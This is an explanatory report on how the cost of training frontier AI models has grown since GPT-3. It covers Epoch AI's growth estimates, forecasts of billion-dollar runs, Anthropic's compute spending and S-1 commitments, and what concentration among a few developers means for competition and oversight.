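- **Does it include idle time and restarts?** For OPT-175B they could nearly double the bill.
- **Are two matching figures independent?** Many articles about GPT-4 repeat one leak or one research group's estimate.
- **Is the difference larger than the error?** Two ownership estimates that differ by less than a factor of three or four don't reliably show which model cost more.

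## Measuring how fast the cost has grown since GPT-3

GPT-4 cost about 20 times as much to train as GPT-3, which OpenAI had released less than three years earlier. That ratio is more reliable than either cost estimate, because setting the depreciation rate too high for every model would make each estimate wrong but hardly change the ratio.

The table covers 13 language models from 2020 to 2023. Epoch AI estimated the amortized costs, which count energy and the hardware value used up in the final training run. The cloud-price costs come from Stanford HAI, except the one for OPT-175B, which Cottier and colleagues estimated. All costs are in 2023 dollars.

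| Model | Published | Training computation (FLOP) | Chips | Amortized cost | Cloud-price cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | GPU | $2 million | $4.3 million |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo (AI21 Labs) | Aug 2021 | 3.7 × 10^23 | GPU | $0.8 million | – |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft, Nvidia) | Oct 2021 | 8.6 × 10^23 | GPU | $4 million | – |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | Dec 2021 | 6.3 × 10^23 | TPU | $0.6 million | – |
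| PaLM (Google) | Apr 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | TPU | $3 million | – |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | May 2022 | 4.3 × 10^23 | GPU | $0.7 million | $1.5 million |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | Nov 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 | GPU | $5 million | – |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | GPU | $40 million | $78 million |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | May 2023 | 7.3 × 10^24 | TPU | $5 million | – |
| Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | Sep 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | GPU | $10 million | – |
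| Titan (Amazon) | Sep 2023 | 4.8 × 10^24 | GPU | $8 million | – |
| Inflection-2 (Inflection AI) | Nov 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | GPU | $10 million | – |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | Dec 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | TPU | $30 million | $191 million |

Meta's LLaMA and Llama 2 are missing because Epoch AI's list has no cost for them.

Cost did not rise in proportion to computation. PaLM took eight times as much computation as GPT-3 but cost only one and a half times as much. The four models trained on TPUs cost between $0.60 and $1.20 per 10^18 FLOP, while those trained on GPUs cost between $1 and about $6.50. Some of that gap comes from the low price Cottier and colleagues assumed for Google's TPUs.

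The simplest way to get a growth rate is to compare two models. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the amortized cost rose 20-fold in 2.8 years, so the yearly factor is

20^(1/2.8) ≈ 2.9.

With Gemini Ultra as the endpoint, the cost rose 15-fold in 3.5 years, or only 2.2-fold a year. At cloud prices, the same two comparisons give similar rates of 2.8-fold and 2.9-fold a year. A growth rate calculated from two models can therefore depend heavily on the choice of models and on how the estimator priced their chips.

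### Fitting a line through 41 models

Cottier and colleagues reduced this problem by using every frontier model from October 2015 to December 2023 that had a cost estimate. These 41 models include image models and game-playing systems as well as language models.

They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the cost:

log10(cost) = a + b × date in years.

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so a cost that multiplies by the same factor every year forms a straight line. Fitting the line means choosing the intercept, a, and the slope, b, that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The slope came to 0.38, so the cost grows by a factor of 10^0.38, or 2.4, each year and doubles about every nine months.

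The 90 percent range for that factor is 2.0 to 2.9, which reflects how widely the models scatter around the line. The scatter is considerable, with publication date accounting for 58 percent of the variation in the logarithm of cost. The range doesn't cover errors that grow over time, such as a chip price estimate that is about right for old models and too low for new ones.

Changing the method made little difference to the estimated growth rate in most of the researchers' tests. The rate was similar when they defined the frontier as the top 3, 5 or 20 models by computation instead of the top 10. An extreme depreciation rate, about twice the usual one, raised the costs by 30 percent on average but did not significantly change their growth rate. Growth was slower, however, when they selected the models furthest above the general trend in computation, a rule that left out many of the earlier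 models.

Using cloud prices instead of amortized costs, the researchers had 36 models and found that costs grew 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 2.1 to 3.1. The difference from 2.4 is not statistically significant. Using cloud prices roughly doubles the estimated cost of a typical frontier model, but it does so for early and late models alike.

Removing the models trained on TPUs had a larger effect. Among the other 22 models, cost grew 3.0-fold a year, with a range of 2.4 to 3.7. (Cottier and colleagues also give this rate as 2.9, because the unrounded figure is about 2.95.) This time the difference from the rate of 2.4 for all the models is statistically significant. The trend line also fits better, with date accounting for 77 percent of the variation.

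The assumed TPU price probably explains part of the slower growth. Cottier and colleagues assumed nearly the same price for every TPU version, while the prices of the Nvidia chips in their data rose from $5,699 for the P100 in 2016 to $15,000 for the A100 in 2020. A flat chip price makes estimated costs grow more slowly. But the cloud-price result didn't depend on that assumption and was still only 2.5-fold, so the choice of models must matter too.

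The purchase price of the training clusters grew 2.5-fold a year, faster than the 2.4-fold growth in amortized costs implies. Training runs were getting about 1.2 times longer each year, and a longer run uses up more of a cluster's value, so cluster prices should have grown only about 2-fold a year (2.4 ÷ 1.2). Cottier and colleagues attribute the difference to the two figures being based on different models, which suggests that the choice of sample alone can shift a growth rate by this much.

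### Why the published rates differ

Estimates of yearly growth range from 1.6-fold to 3.5-fold, even though Epoch AI produced or helped produce all of them:

| Models | Period | Cost measured | Yearly growth (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 frontier models | 2015–2023 | Amortized hardware and energy | 2.4 (2.0–2.9) |
| 22 frontier models, no TPUs | 2015–2023 | Amortized hardware and energy | 3.0 (2.4–3.7) |
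| 36 frontier models | 2015–2023 | Cloud price | 2.5 (2.1–3.1) |
| 124 notable systems | 2009–2022 | Hardware only | 3.1 (2.3–3.6) |
| 25 large-scale systems | 2015–2022 | Hardware only | 1.6 (1.3–2.5) |
| Frontier language models | Since 2020 | Training cost | 3.5 |

The fourth and fifth rows come from Epoch AI's January 2023 study, which gives growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Its main result was 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, which is a factor of 3.1.

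That study used a simpler method. For most systems, it estimated cost from the amount of computation, assuming that every developer achieved 35 percent utilization and replaced its hardware after two years. It took the price of computing speed from a general trend for GPUs instead of looking up the chips used. It left out servers, networks and electricity, which lowers the individual cost estimates but has little effect on growth as long as those items remain a steady share of the total.

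The sample matters more, because its 124 systems were notable for many reasons and most were far from the frontier. On the fitted line, the hardware cost of a typical system rose from 2 cents in 2009 to $80,000 in 2022. Much of that rise came from researchers moving from a single chip to large clusters, which was a one-time change.

The same study found growth of only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.6-fold, for its 25 large-scale systems, which used far more computation than was usual at the time. Two of the earliest were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing programs from 2017. They were so much larger than their contemporaries that they make the trend line flatter. The study also noted that the gap between 1.6-fold and 3.1-fold growth couldn't last, because the average system would soon have overtaken the large ones.

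Game-playing systems also help explain the difference between the first row and the last. These are the models in Epoch AI's current list that cost more than any listed before them, starting in 2017:

| Record holder | Purpose | Published | Amortized cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind) | Playing Go | Oct 2017 | $0.6 million |
| OpenAI Five (OpenAI) | Playing the video game Dota 2 | Dec 2019 | $4 million |
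| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | Language | Nov 2022 | $5 million |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Language, images | Mar 2023 | $40 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Language | Jul 2024 | $50 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Language, images, speech | Jul 2025 | $500 million |

GPT-3 never held the record for training cost, because OpenAI had already spent twice as much on OpenAI Five, a system that played a video game. From OpenAI Five to GPT-4, the record rose tenfold in a little over three years, or about 2-fold a year. Counting only language models, the record starts at $2 million with GPT-3 and grows 2.9-fold a year. This trend is steeper than the one for AI as a whole because it starts in 2020, just as developers were shifting their largest budgets from games to language.

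Epoch AI still gives 2.4-fold for large-scale models in general, but its dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives 3.5-fold alongside its figures for frontier language models. The higher rate better describes the models in this history, while the lower one is better for comparing AI spending over a decade.

Neither describes a typical year. The record cost hardly moved between the end of 2019 and late 2022. GPT-4 then raised it eightfold within four months, Llama 3.1 raised it by only another quarter, and Grok 4 multiplied it by ten. Developers build a new cluster every couple of years and train their largest models on it, so costs rise in jumps that a fitted line smooths out.

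### Computation grows faster than cost

Training cost is the amount of computation multiplied by its price. The computation used for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. Computing speed per dollar of AI chips has grown about 1.49-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's dashboard, so the same arithmetic costs about a third less each year. Dividing one by the other gives

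5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4.

This is close to the 3.5-fold growth in cost that Epoch AI reports. In orders of magnitude, the division becomes a subtraction: 0.70 − 0.17 = 0.53, and 10^0.53 is again about 3.4.

The match is closer than the inputs justify, since one trend begins in 2020 and the other in 2023. Epoch AI also gives a 90 percent range of 4-fold to 6-fold for the annual growth in computation. With the same improvement in chips, cost would grow between 2.7-fold and 4-fold a year.

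Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-4 allows a check using figures from the same period. Computation grew 67-fold between the two models, or 4.5-fold a year, while the amortized cost of 10^18 FLOP fell from about $6.40 to $1.90, or by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Dividing 4.5 by 1.5 gives 3-fold growth in cost a year, which agrees with the 2.9-fold annual figure apart from rounding.

The price of computation also falls unevenly. Epoch AI found that speed per dollar was nearly flat from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100. A developer that wanted five times the computation had to pay almost five times as much while prices were flat, but only about two and a half times as much once Blackwell chips were widely available.

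Cheaper chips have therefore slowed the rise in cost without coming close to stopping it. If developers had kept the amount of computation constant, the cost of a frontier run would have fallen by a third every year. (The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability is a separate matter, because it also depends on better training methods.)

### The billion-dollar forecasts

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues predicted that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They started from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 and assumed that growth would continue at 2.4-fold a year. Reaching $1 billion takes a 25-fold increase, so the time required is

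ln 25 ÷ ln 2.4 ≈ 3.7 years,

which leads to November 2026. By January 2027 the trend would be at about $1.1 billion.

The date is very uncertain because it depends on both the growth rate and the starting cost. If costs grew 2.0-fold a year, the low end of the range, they would reach a billion dollars in November 2027. At 2.9-fold, the high end, they would have reached it in March 2026. GPT-4's amortized cost could have been anywhere from $12 million to $160 million. With 2.4-fold growth, the lower figure gives a date of April 2028 and the higher one April 2025.

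As of early December 2026, no training run in Epoch AI's list has reached $1 billion, and the most expensive is still Grok 4, at $500 million. A chart in *The price of the frontier*, by the writer Dror Poleg, uses Epoch AI's data to track the record training cost through July 2026. It shows a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4.

Grok 4 cost more to train than the trend predicted. Growth of 2.4-fold a year gives about $300 million for July 2025, when Grok 4 came out, but costs grew 3.0-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. If costs had then grown 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4's level, a model costing $1 billion to train would have appeared by the end of April 2026.

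But the lead may come partly from how Epoch AI priced the run. Its $500 million figure works out to about $2 for each of an estimated 246 million H100-hours, which is a typical rental price. GPT-4's amortized cost was 70 cents per A100-hour, about half the rental price. If xAI paid $30,000 for each H100 and began training in early 2025, the method Cottier and colleagues used for GPT-4 would give about $1.20 an hour and a total of $300 million, almost exactly on the trend.

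At cloud prices, training costs have grown by less than 2.5-fold a year since Gemini Ultra, which cost $191 million in December 2023. At that rate, they would have reached about $820 million by July 2025. Grok 4's chip-hours cost about $490 million at $2 each, or $740 million at $3. But Grok 4 isn't enough to establish whether growth has sped up or slowed down since 2023.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected costs to rise much sooner. In an April 2024 interview, he said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year, and up to $10 billion within the next two years. Cottier and colleagues, who cite the interview, took him to mean amortized cost. By that measure, no known 2024 run came close to $1 billion. The most expensive in Epoch AI's list for that year is Llama 3.1 405B, at $50 million.

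The strongest evidence for Amodei's first prediction is GPT-4.5, from early 2025, whose final run cost about $390 million at rental prices by Epoch AI's middle estimate. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's ranges for chips, days and hourly price give costs of $130 million and $1.2 billion. Including experiments, using Cottier and colleagues' multiplier of 2.2, would raise the middle estimate to about $860 million, close to $1 billion. Amodei could also have meant the cost of the cluster, since the one used for GPT-4 had already cost an estimated $800 million. His second prediction has been less accurate, because the most expensive known run cost a twentieth of $10 billion.

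The January 2023 study, whose highest cost estimate was $3.27 million for Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, also forecast future costs. Its author's best guess for the most expensive training run of 2025 was $380 million, with a 90 percent range of $55 million to $1.5 billion. Grok 4's cost fell well inside that range. For a typical large-scale system, the study's trend line projected a cost of only $80 million at the beginning of 2030. Grok 4 is far from typical, but it cost six times that amount four and a half years earlier.

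The author also expected growth to slow during the 2020s because developers could not keep increasing their budgets so quickly. He assumed that costs would grow 1.6-fold a year from 2025, which would bring the most expensive training run to $233 billion in 2040, about 1 percent of American GDP in 2021. Starting from Grok 4 instead, costs would pass that amount in 2032 if they grew 2.4-fold a year, and in 2030 if they grew 3.5-fold. Nobody has shown that developers could finance growth at either of these faster rates.

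### Company totals in place of model costs

There is much less evidence on the costs of individual models since 2023. Epoch AI's list has costs for seven models published in 2023, seven in 2024, one in 2025 and none in 2026. The absence of billion-dollar models from such a list is weak evidence that none exist.

Company accounts have partly filled the gap. Anthropic's computing expenses rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Half-year figures from the company's stock market filing, which appear in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), fill in part of the path:

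| Period | Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense | At a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | $0.43 billion |
| First half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | $4.7 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | $17.9 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | Nearly $40 billion |

Epoch AI calculates the growth at about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, which started from a much larger base and still has the bigger budget. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

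Some of Anthropic's latest increase in spending reflects higher prices. In the third quarter the company bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, about half of its total. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company as saying that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. Its supply of computing must therefore have grown more slowly than its spending.

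A more serious problem is that these totals include the cost of serving users as well as the cost of training models. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was more than 11 times that of a year earlier, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the latest growth came from higher usage.

Total computing expense can therefore grow at quite a different rate from spending on research. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, Anthropic's computing expense grew 3.8-fold while its revenue grew 14-fold. If serving users took 20 percent of the computing expense at the start and that part then grew tenfold, it would have risen from $0.5 billion to $4.7 billion. The rest, which pays for research and training, would have grown only 2.3-fold, from $1.9 billion to $4.3 billion. The 20 percent and the tenfold growth are invented, and their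 accuracy can't be checked from the filing's total. Epoch AI separates Anthropic's research computing from the rest, but it relies on press reports about the company's finances.

Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's spending on research computing and inference in 2024 add up to $6.8 billion. Final training runs account for only about 7 percent of that, so treating the company's whole computing bill as the cost of training its models would overstate that cost by a factor of about 14.

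The same figures make it likely that somebody has now trained a billion-dollar model. GPT-4.5's final run took nearly 6 percent of OpenAI's 2024 computing budget. The same share of the company's $50 billion budget for 2026 would be about $2.9 billion at rental prices, or perhaps half that as an amortized cost. OpenAI may well have spent a smaller share on any one run, as it probably did with GPT-5, but a billion-dollar run at rental prices would take only 2 percent of the 2026 budget.

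## Who can pay to build frontier models

No university and almost no startup could afford the $50 billion of computing that OpenAI plans for 2026. Rising costs have clearly changed which kinds of organization can train a frontier model, but their effect on the number of developers is less clear. By a rough count, two developers were training language models near the largest scale in 2020, at least five were in 2023, and about five have the chips to do so in 2026.

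### Why high costs favor a few developers

Vipra and Korinek (2023) made the economic case in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, a working paper for the Brookings Institution. They expect the market for the most capable models to tend toward natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. The cost of developing a model is the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so

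average cost = development cost ÷ units sold + cost of serving one unit.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop, and customers buy a billion units a year, each costing $2 to serve. A single developer breaks even at $3 a unit. If two developers split the market, each must charge $4 to break even, and if ten do, each must charge $12.

By the same formula, a larger market could offset this effect. If customers buy 10 billion units and development still costs $1 billion, ten developers can break even at $3. Rising development costs therefore reduce the number of developers only if they grow faster than the market, and recently the market seems to have grown faster. Training costs for frontier language models have risen about 3.5-fold a year, while Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Anthropic may have taken some customers from rivals, though, so the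 whole market has probably grown more slowly than Anthropic's revenue.

A growing market may not make room for more firms. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton studied industries in which firms improve their products through fixed spending, such as research. As the market grows, the leaders spend more to stay ahead, which raises the cost of joining them. Frontier AI fits this description well, because developers choose to spend $500 million on a training run to offer the better model that customers prefer. Vipra and Korinek expect intense competition among models behind the frontier, where developers don't have to match the leaders' spending.

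A newcomer also has to raise money before it has anything to sell. Cottier and colleagues found that buying a training cluster costs 10 to 100 times the value that a single run uses up. For data centers on the current scale, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the typical up-front cost of one gigawatt of capacity at $38 billion. But an owner can often recover part of this money, as xAI does by renting data center capacity to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. A failed entrant would therefore lose less than the up-front price, at least while chips are scarce.

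That scarcity also makes entry harder. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that developers often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. If they buy too much, their margins shrink, and if they buy too little, customers hit usage limits and leave. Established developers reserve chips years ahead, while newcomers have to take what remains at short-term prices. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that rental prices rose by about 30 percent in the early months of 2026 and identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause.

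### Universities fell behind first

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) documented the gap between universities and industry. They compared who published in 57 computer science conferences before and after 2012, when deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, unexpectedly took off. Across the 171,394 papers they collected, large technology firms and the world's top 50 universities increased their presence at the major AI conferences, while universities ranked between 201 and 500 lost ground.

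Ahmed and Wahed used the rest of the data to build a statistical estimate of what would have happened without deep learning. They attributed the split to unequal access to computing power, but they had only indirect evidence for this, from analyzing the text of papers. Firms were also hiring many of the best researchers in those years. The study's evidence that a gap opened is stronger than its evidence that computing power alone caused it.

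In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) surveyed data on who does compute-intensive research. They found that academic-only teams had become less common in such work, especially on large general-purpose models. Academics were instead increasingly studying and adapting models that companies had already trained and released. Their main worry is that universities will be less able to check influential models independently.

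By 2025 industry was producing over 90 percent of notable models, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 index. The "notable" category extends well beyond frontier models, so universities have lost ground even among models that cost far less to train.

### Counting the developers

No one publishes a settled list of frontier developers, and the count depends on where the cutoff is set. One simple rule is to include every developer that has trained a language model with at least a tenth of the computation used for the largest one known at the time.

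| Date | Largest known run | Developers within a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3, 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | OpenAI, Google |
| November 2023 | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | OpenAI, Google, Inflection AI, Amazon, Technology Innovation Institute |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP | Google, OpenAI, Inflection AI |
| 2026 | No estimate for this year's models | By access to chips: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI |

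Google qualifies in 2020 because of Meena, a chatbot that took about a third as much computation to train as GPT-3, according to Patterson and colleagues. The 2023 rows include only models with a cost estimate, so they leave out Anthropic and xAI. Both released models that year and may well have met the cutoff in November. Two developers dropped off the list within a month when Google released Gemini Ultra. The last row uses a different test because the leading developers no longer disclose enough to apply the first one.

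The number of developers therefore rose while costs were rising fastest and has since stayed about the same or fallen somewhat. Which developers are in the group has changed more than how many there are. Inflection AI effectively left in March 2024, when Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff. Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute came within a factor of six of GPT-4 but isn't among the five with the most chips now. Meta joined in 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B.

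xAI is the best evidence against the idea that cost has closed the frontier. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and two years later it trained Grok 4, still the largest known run. But few founders could follow the same path. Musk was already among the richest people in the world, and xAI's owner, SpaceX, raised $75 billion in its own stock market listing in June 2026. xAI shows that a new company can reach the frontier if its backers have tens of billions of dollars.

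### Who owns the chips and who uses them

According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

A different group of companies leads in using the chips to develop frontier models. Epoch AI estimated how much the five best-equipped developers had at the end of 2025, expressed as the number of H100s with the same computing speed:

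| Developer | H100 equivalents | Source of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Mainly rented |
| Anthropic | Probably 1 million or more | Mainly rented |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | Mostly its own data centers |
| Google DeepMind | Perhaps slightly under half of Google's 4 million | Its parent company |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million | Mostly its parent company |

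OpenAI's figure is the most reliable, because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centers. The figures for Google and Meta are rough, because both companies also use their chips to rank posts and choose advertisements, and Google rents many of its chips to customers. Together the five developers probably used less than half of the world's operating AI chips. The rest went to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and work outside language, such as biology and robotics.

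OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI computing power, which leaves room for other developers, but that may not last. OpenAI had been quadrupling its computing power each year while the world total tripled. If two developers with a combined 20 percent both grew at OpenAI's rate and the world total kept tripling, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, but it shows that the leaders could leave other developers short of chips without changing what they do now.

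### Reaching the frontier on rented chips

Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus a company files before selling shares in the United States, shows how a developer can reach the frontier without first building its own data centers. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the company's capital spending in the first half of 2026 at only $482 million, which is about what xAI's final training run for Grok 4 cost. Anthropic spent nearly 19 times as much on computing in the same six months, almost all of it to use other companies' hardware.

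*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised about $141 billion by then and had $131 billion on hand. A single round in late May brought in $65 billion. On November 18 the company priced its shares at $83, and the offering raised more than $81.3 billion, the most of any initial public offering, not counting the underwriters' extra shares (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026).

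Anthropic needs such large reserves because it has committed to paying for computing many years into the future. Published totals for these commitments differ widely, partly because the October filing left the total blank and reporters added up different parts of the spending. Anthropic filled in the figure on November 2 and raised it on November 10 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

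| Published total | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion in contracts, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for capacity starting in 2028–2031 | Forlini |
| $630 billion | Seven contracts for computing services and equipment leases | Tully |
| About $800 billion | A commentator's reading of the October filing | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, November 2 | Rijo |
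| $900.9 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, November 10 | EconoTimes |

The last figure is the best one to use for the company's total obligations, but it leaves out contracts without a fixed price. At the time of the November 2 filing, Anthropic expected to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for these, which would bring the total above $1 trillion. On the other hand, EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) that about $213.8 billion of the earlier $895.4 billion was for deals that Anthropic could end or that had conditions still to meet. None of these totals is a training cost, because they cover serving customers as well as research, and some payments run until 2045.

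Three cloud companies account for 31 percent of the November 2 total. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts the minimum payments at $121.3 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, over about seven to ten years. Anthropic owes these amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, and if it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. The Microsoft contract is a little looser, because Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

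Anthropic also agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029. It will pay another $125.2 billion in rent on five-year leases for Anthropic Direct, a plan to equip data centers largely for its own use. Its partners find the land and power and manage the buildings. The plan will give Anthropic more control over its hardware but require far more capital than it has needed until now.

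Anthropic can afford the first year of these payments. It owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion, and it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale. Its ability to make the later payments depends on growth. Through 2030 it has to pay $451.6 billion, an average of about $106 billion a year, which is over one and a half times its present annualized revenue. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that it plans for a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints.

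### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Google rents computing power to Anthropic, designs many of the chips, owns part of the company, buys its models and competes with it through Gemini. Amazon and Microsoft are also suppliers, investors, customers and competitors. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in the prospectus that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that help them compete.

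Suppliers that invest in Anthropic don't necessarily get votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), "strategic business partners" are the main holders of a class of shares that generally has no voting rights. A supplier could still influence Anthropic through its contracts, for example by delivering chips late or charging more at renewal. Anthropic limits this risk by using several kinds of chip from several suppliers.

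Competition authorities began examining such arrangements when they were much smaller. The US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from the companies in January 2024. A year later, its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had received equity, rights to be consulted or to limit the developers' dealings with others, and in some cases a share of revenue. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services.

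The staff said the partnerships could harm competition by reducing other developers' access to computing power and engineers, making it costly for a developer to switch clouds, and giving the cloud company sensitive technical and business information that its rivals lack. The report doesn't conclude that anyone broke the law.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed individual deals and intervened in none of them. In 2024 it decided that Amazon's investment in Anthropic fell outside its merger rules and that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had influenced OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it. These decisions concerned the authority's power to investigate, so they don't establish that the partnerships were harmless. It treated only Microsoft's hiring of Inflection AI's staff as a merger, and cleared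 it because it expected no substantial loss of competition.

All of this predates most of Anthropic's present contracts. Anthropic and its suppliers now depend on each other. A cloud company that expects more than $100 billion from Anthropic has a strong interest in keeping it in business, so it is less likely to cut Anthropic off. Smaller developers that want the same chips but have no such contract lack this protection.

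### Whether investors will keep paying

In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI used Anthropic to test whether a lack of capital will soon limit the growth of computing power. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit.

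The larger part of the debt is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. Investors lend to a company that exists only for this deal. It buys the chips in stages and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the chips. Broadcom, which sells the systems, also guarantees part of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

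| Part of the debt | Amount | Broadcom's support | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, repaid before B | $6 billion | Yes | 1 point above US Treasury bonds |
| A2, repaid before B | $24 billion | Yes | 5.75% |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | No | 8.5% |

The B lenders ask for 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. On $24 billion, that difference is $660 million a year, which is the most that Broadcom's guarantee could be saving on the A2 debt. The true saving is smaller, because the B lenders also charge extra for being repaid last.

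The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centers. Investors lent it to separate project companies, which will rent the finished buildings to Fluidstack, a cloud company that will supply Anthropic. Google protects the lenders against part of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

Much of this borrowing took place before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026, so lenders were not simply reacting to its success. But investors without a guarantee from Broadcom provided only 13 percent of the debt for the chips. A developer without a large supplier's support would probably have to pay more to borrow on this scale, or be unable to do so. Supplier guarantees make it easier for developers with little capital to build frontier models, but they also give companies like Google and Broadcom more say over which developers can.

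By contrast, an article in The Information about a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda describes capital as the primary bottleneck. All three companies need to raise a lot of money, so they have reason to emphasize the problem. The two views may also concern different borrowers. Epoch AI studied Anthropic, one of the fastest-growing companies in history, while smaller cloud companies have to borrow without comparable revenue or partners.

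Anthropic's finances gave investors reasons for doubt in the autumn of 2026. Its customers can leave at any time, but its computing bills are fixed, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, according to Nolan, and the company returned to an operating loss. It earned about $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter and $1.72 in the third.

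In late October Tully reported that Anthropic was expected to sell about $100 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion. Three weeks later the company sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that the price was still above the range Anthropic had proposed. Investors had become more cautious about the company's value but still gave it one of the largest sums that any company has raised.

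Epoch AI's conclusion therefore holds for the near term, but the debt it studied equals less than 6 percent of what Anthropic has since promised to pay. The large cloud companies can fund only so much of the rest. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. If the leading developers eventually use most of the world's AI chips, total investment would have to more than double every year for their computing power to grow fourfold annually. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

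### What having few developers means for oversight

Some people who worry about the dangers of AI see an advantage in having few developers. Five companies can negotiate a safety agreement more easily than fifty, and a regulator can inspect all five. Their largest data centers are also hard to hide. If a frontier model cost $1 million, thousands of groups could build one, and an agreement among the leaders would accomplish little.

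The opposing worry is that a few private companies will make decisions that affect everyone, with little outside scrutiny. Universities can't train comparable models to check the companies' claims, and the companies disclose less than they used to. A government that depends on these companies for advice or its own AI systems may find it harder to regulate them.

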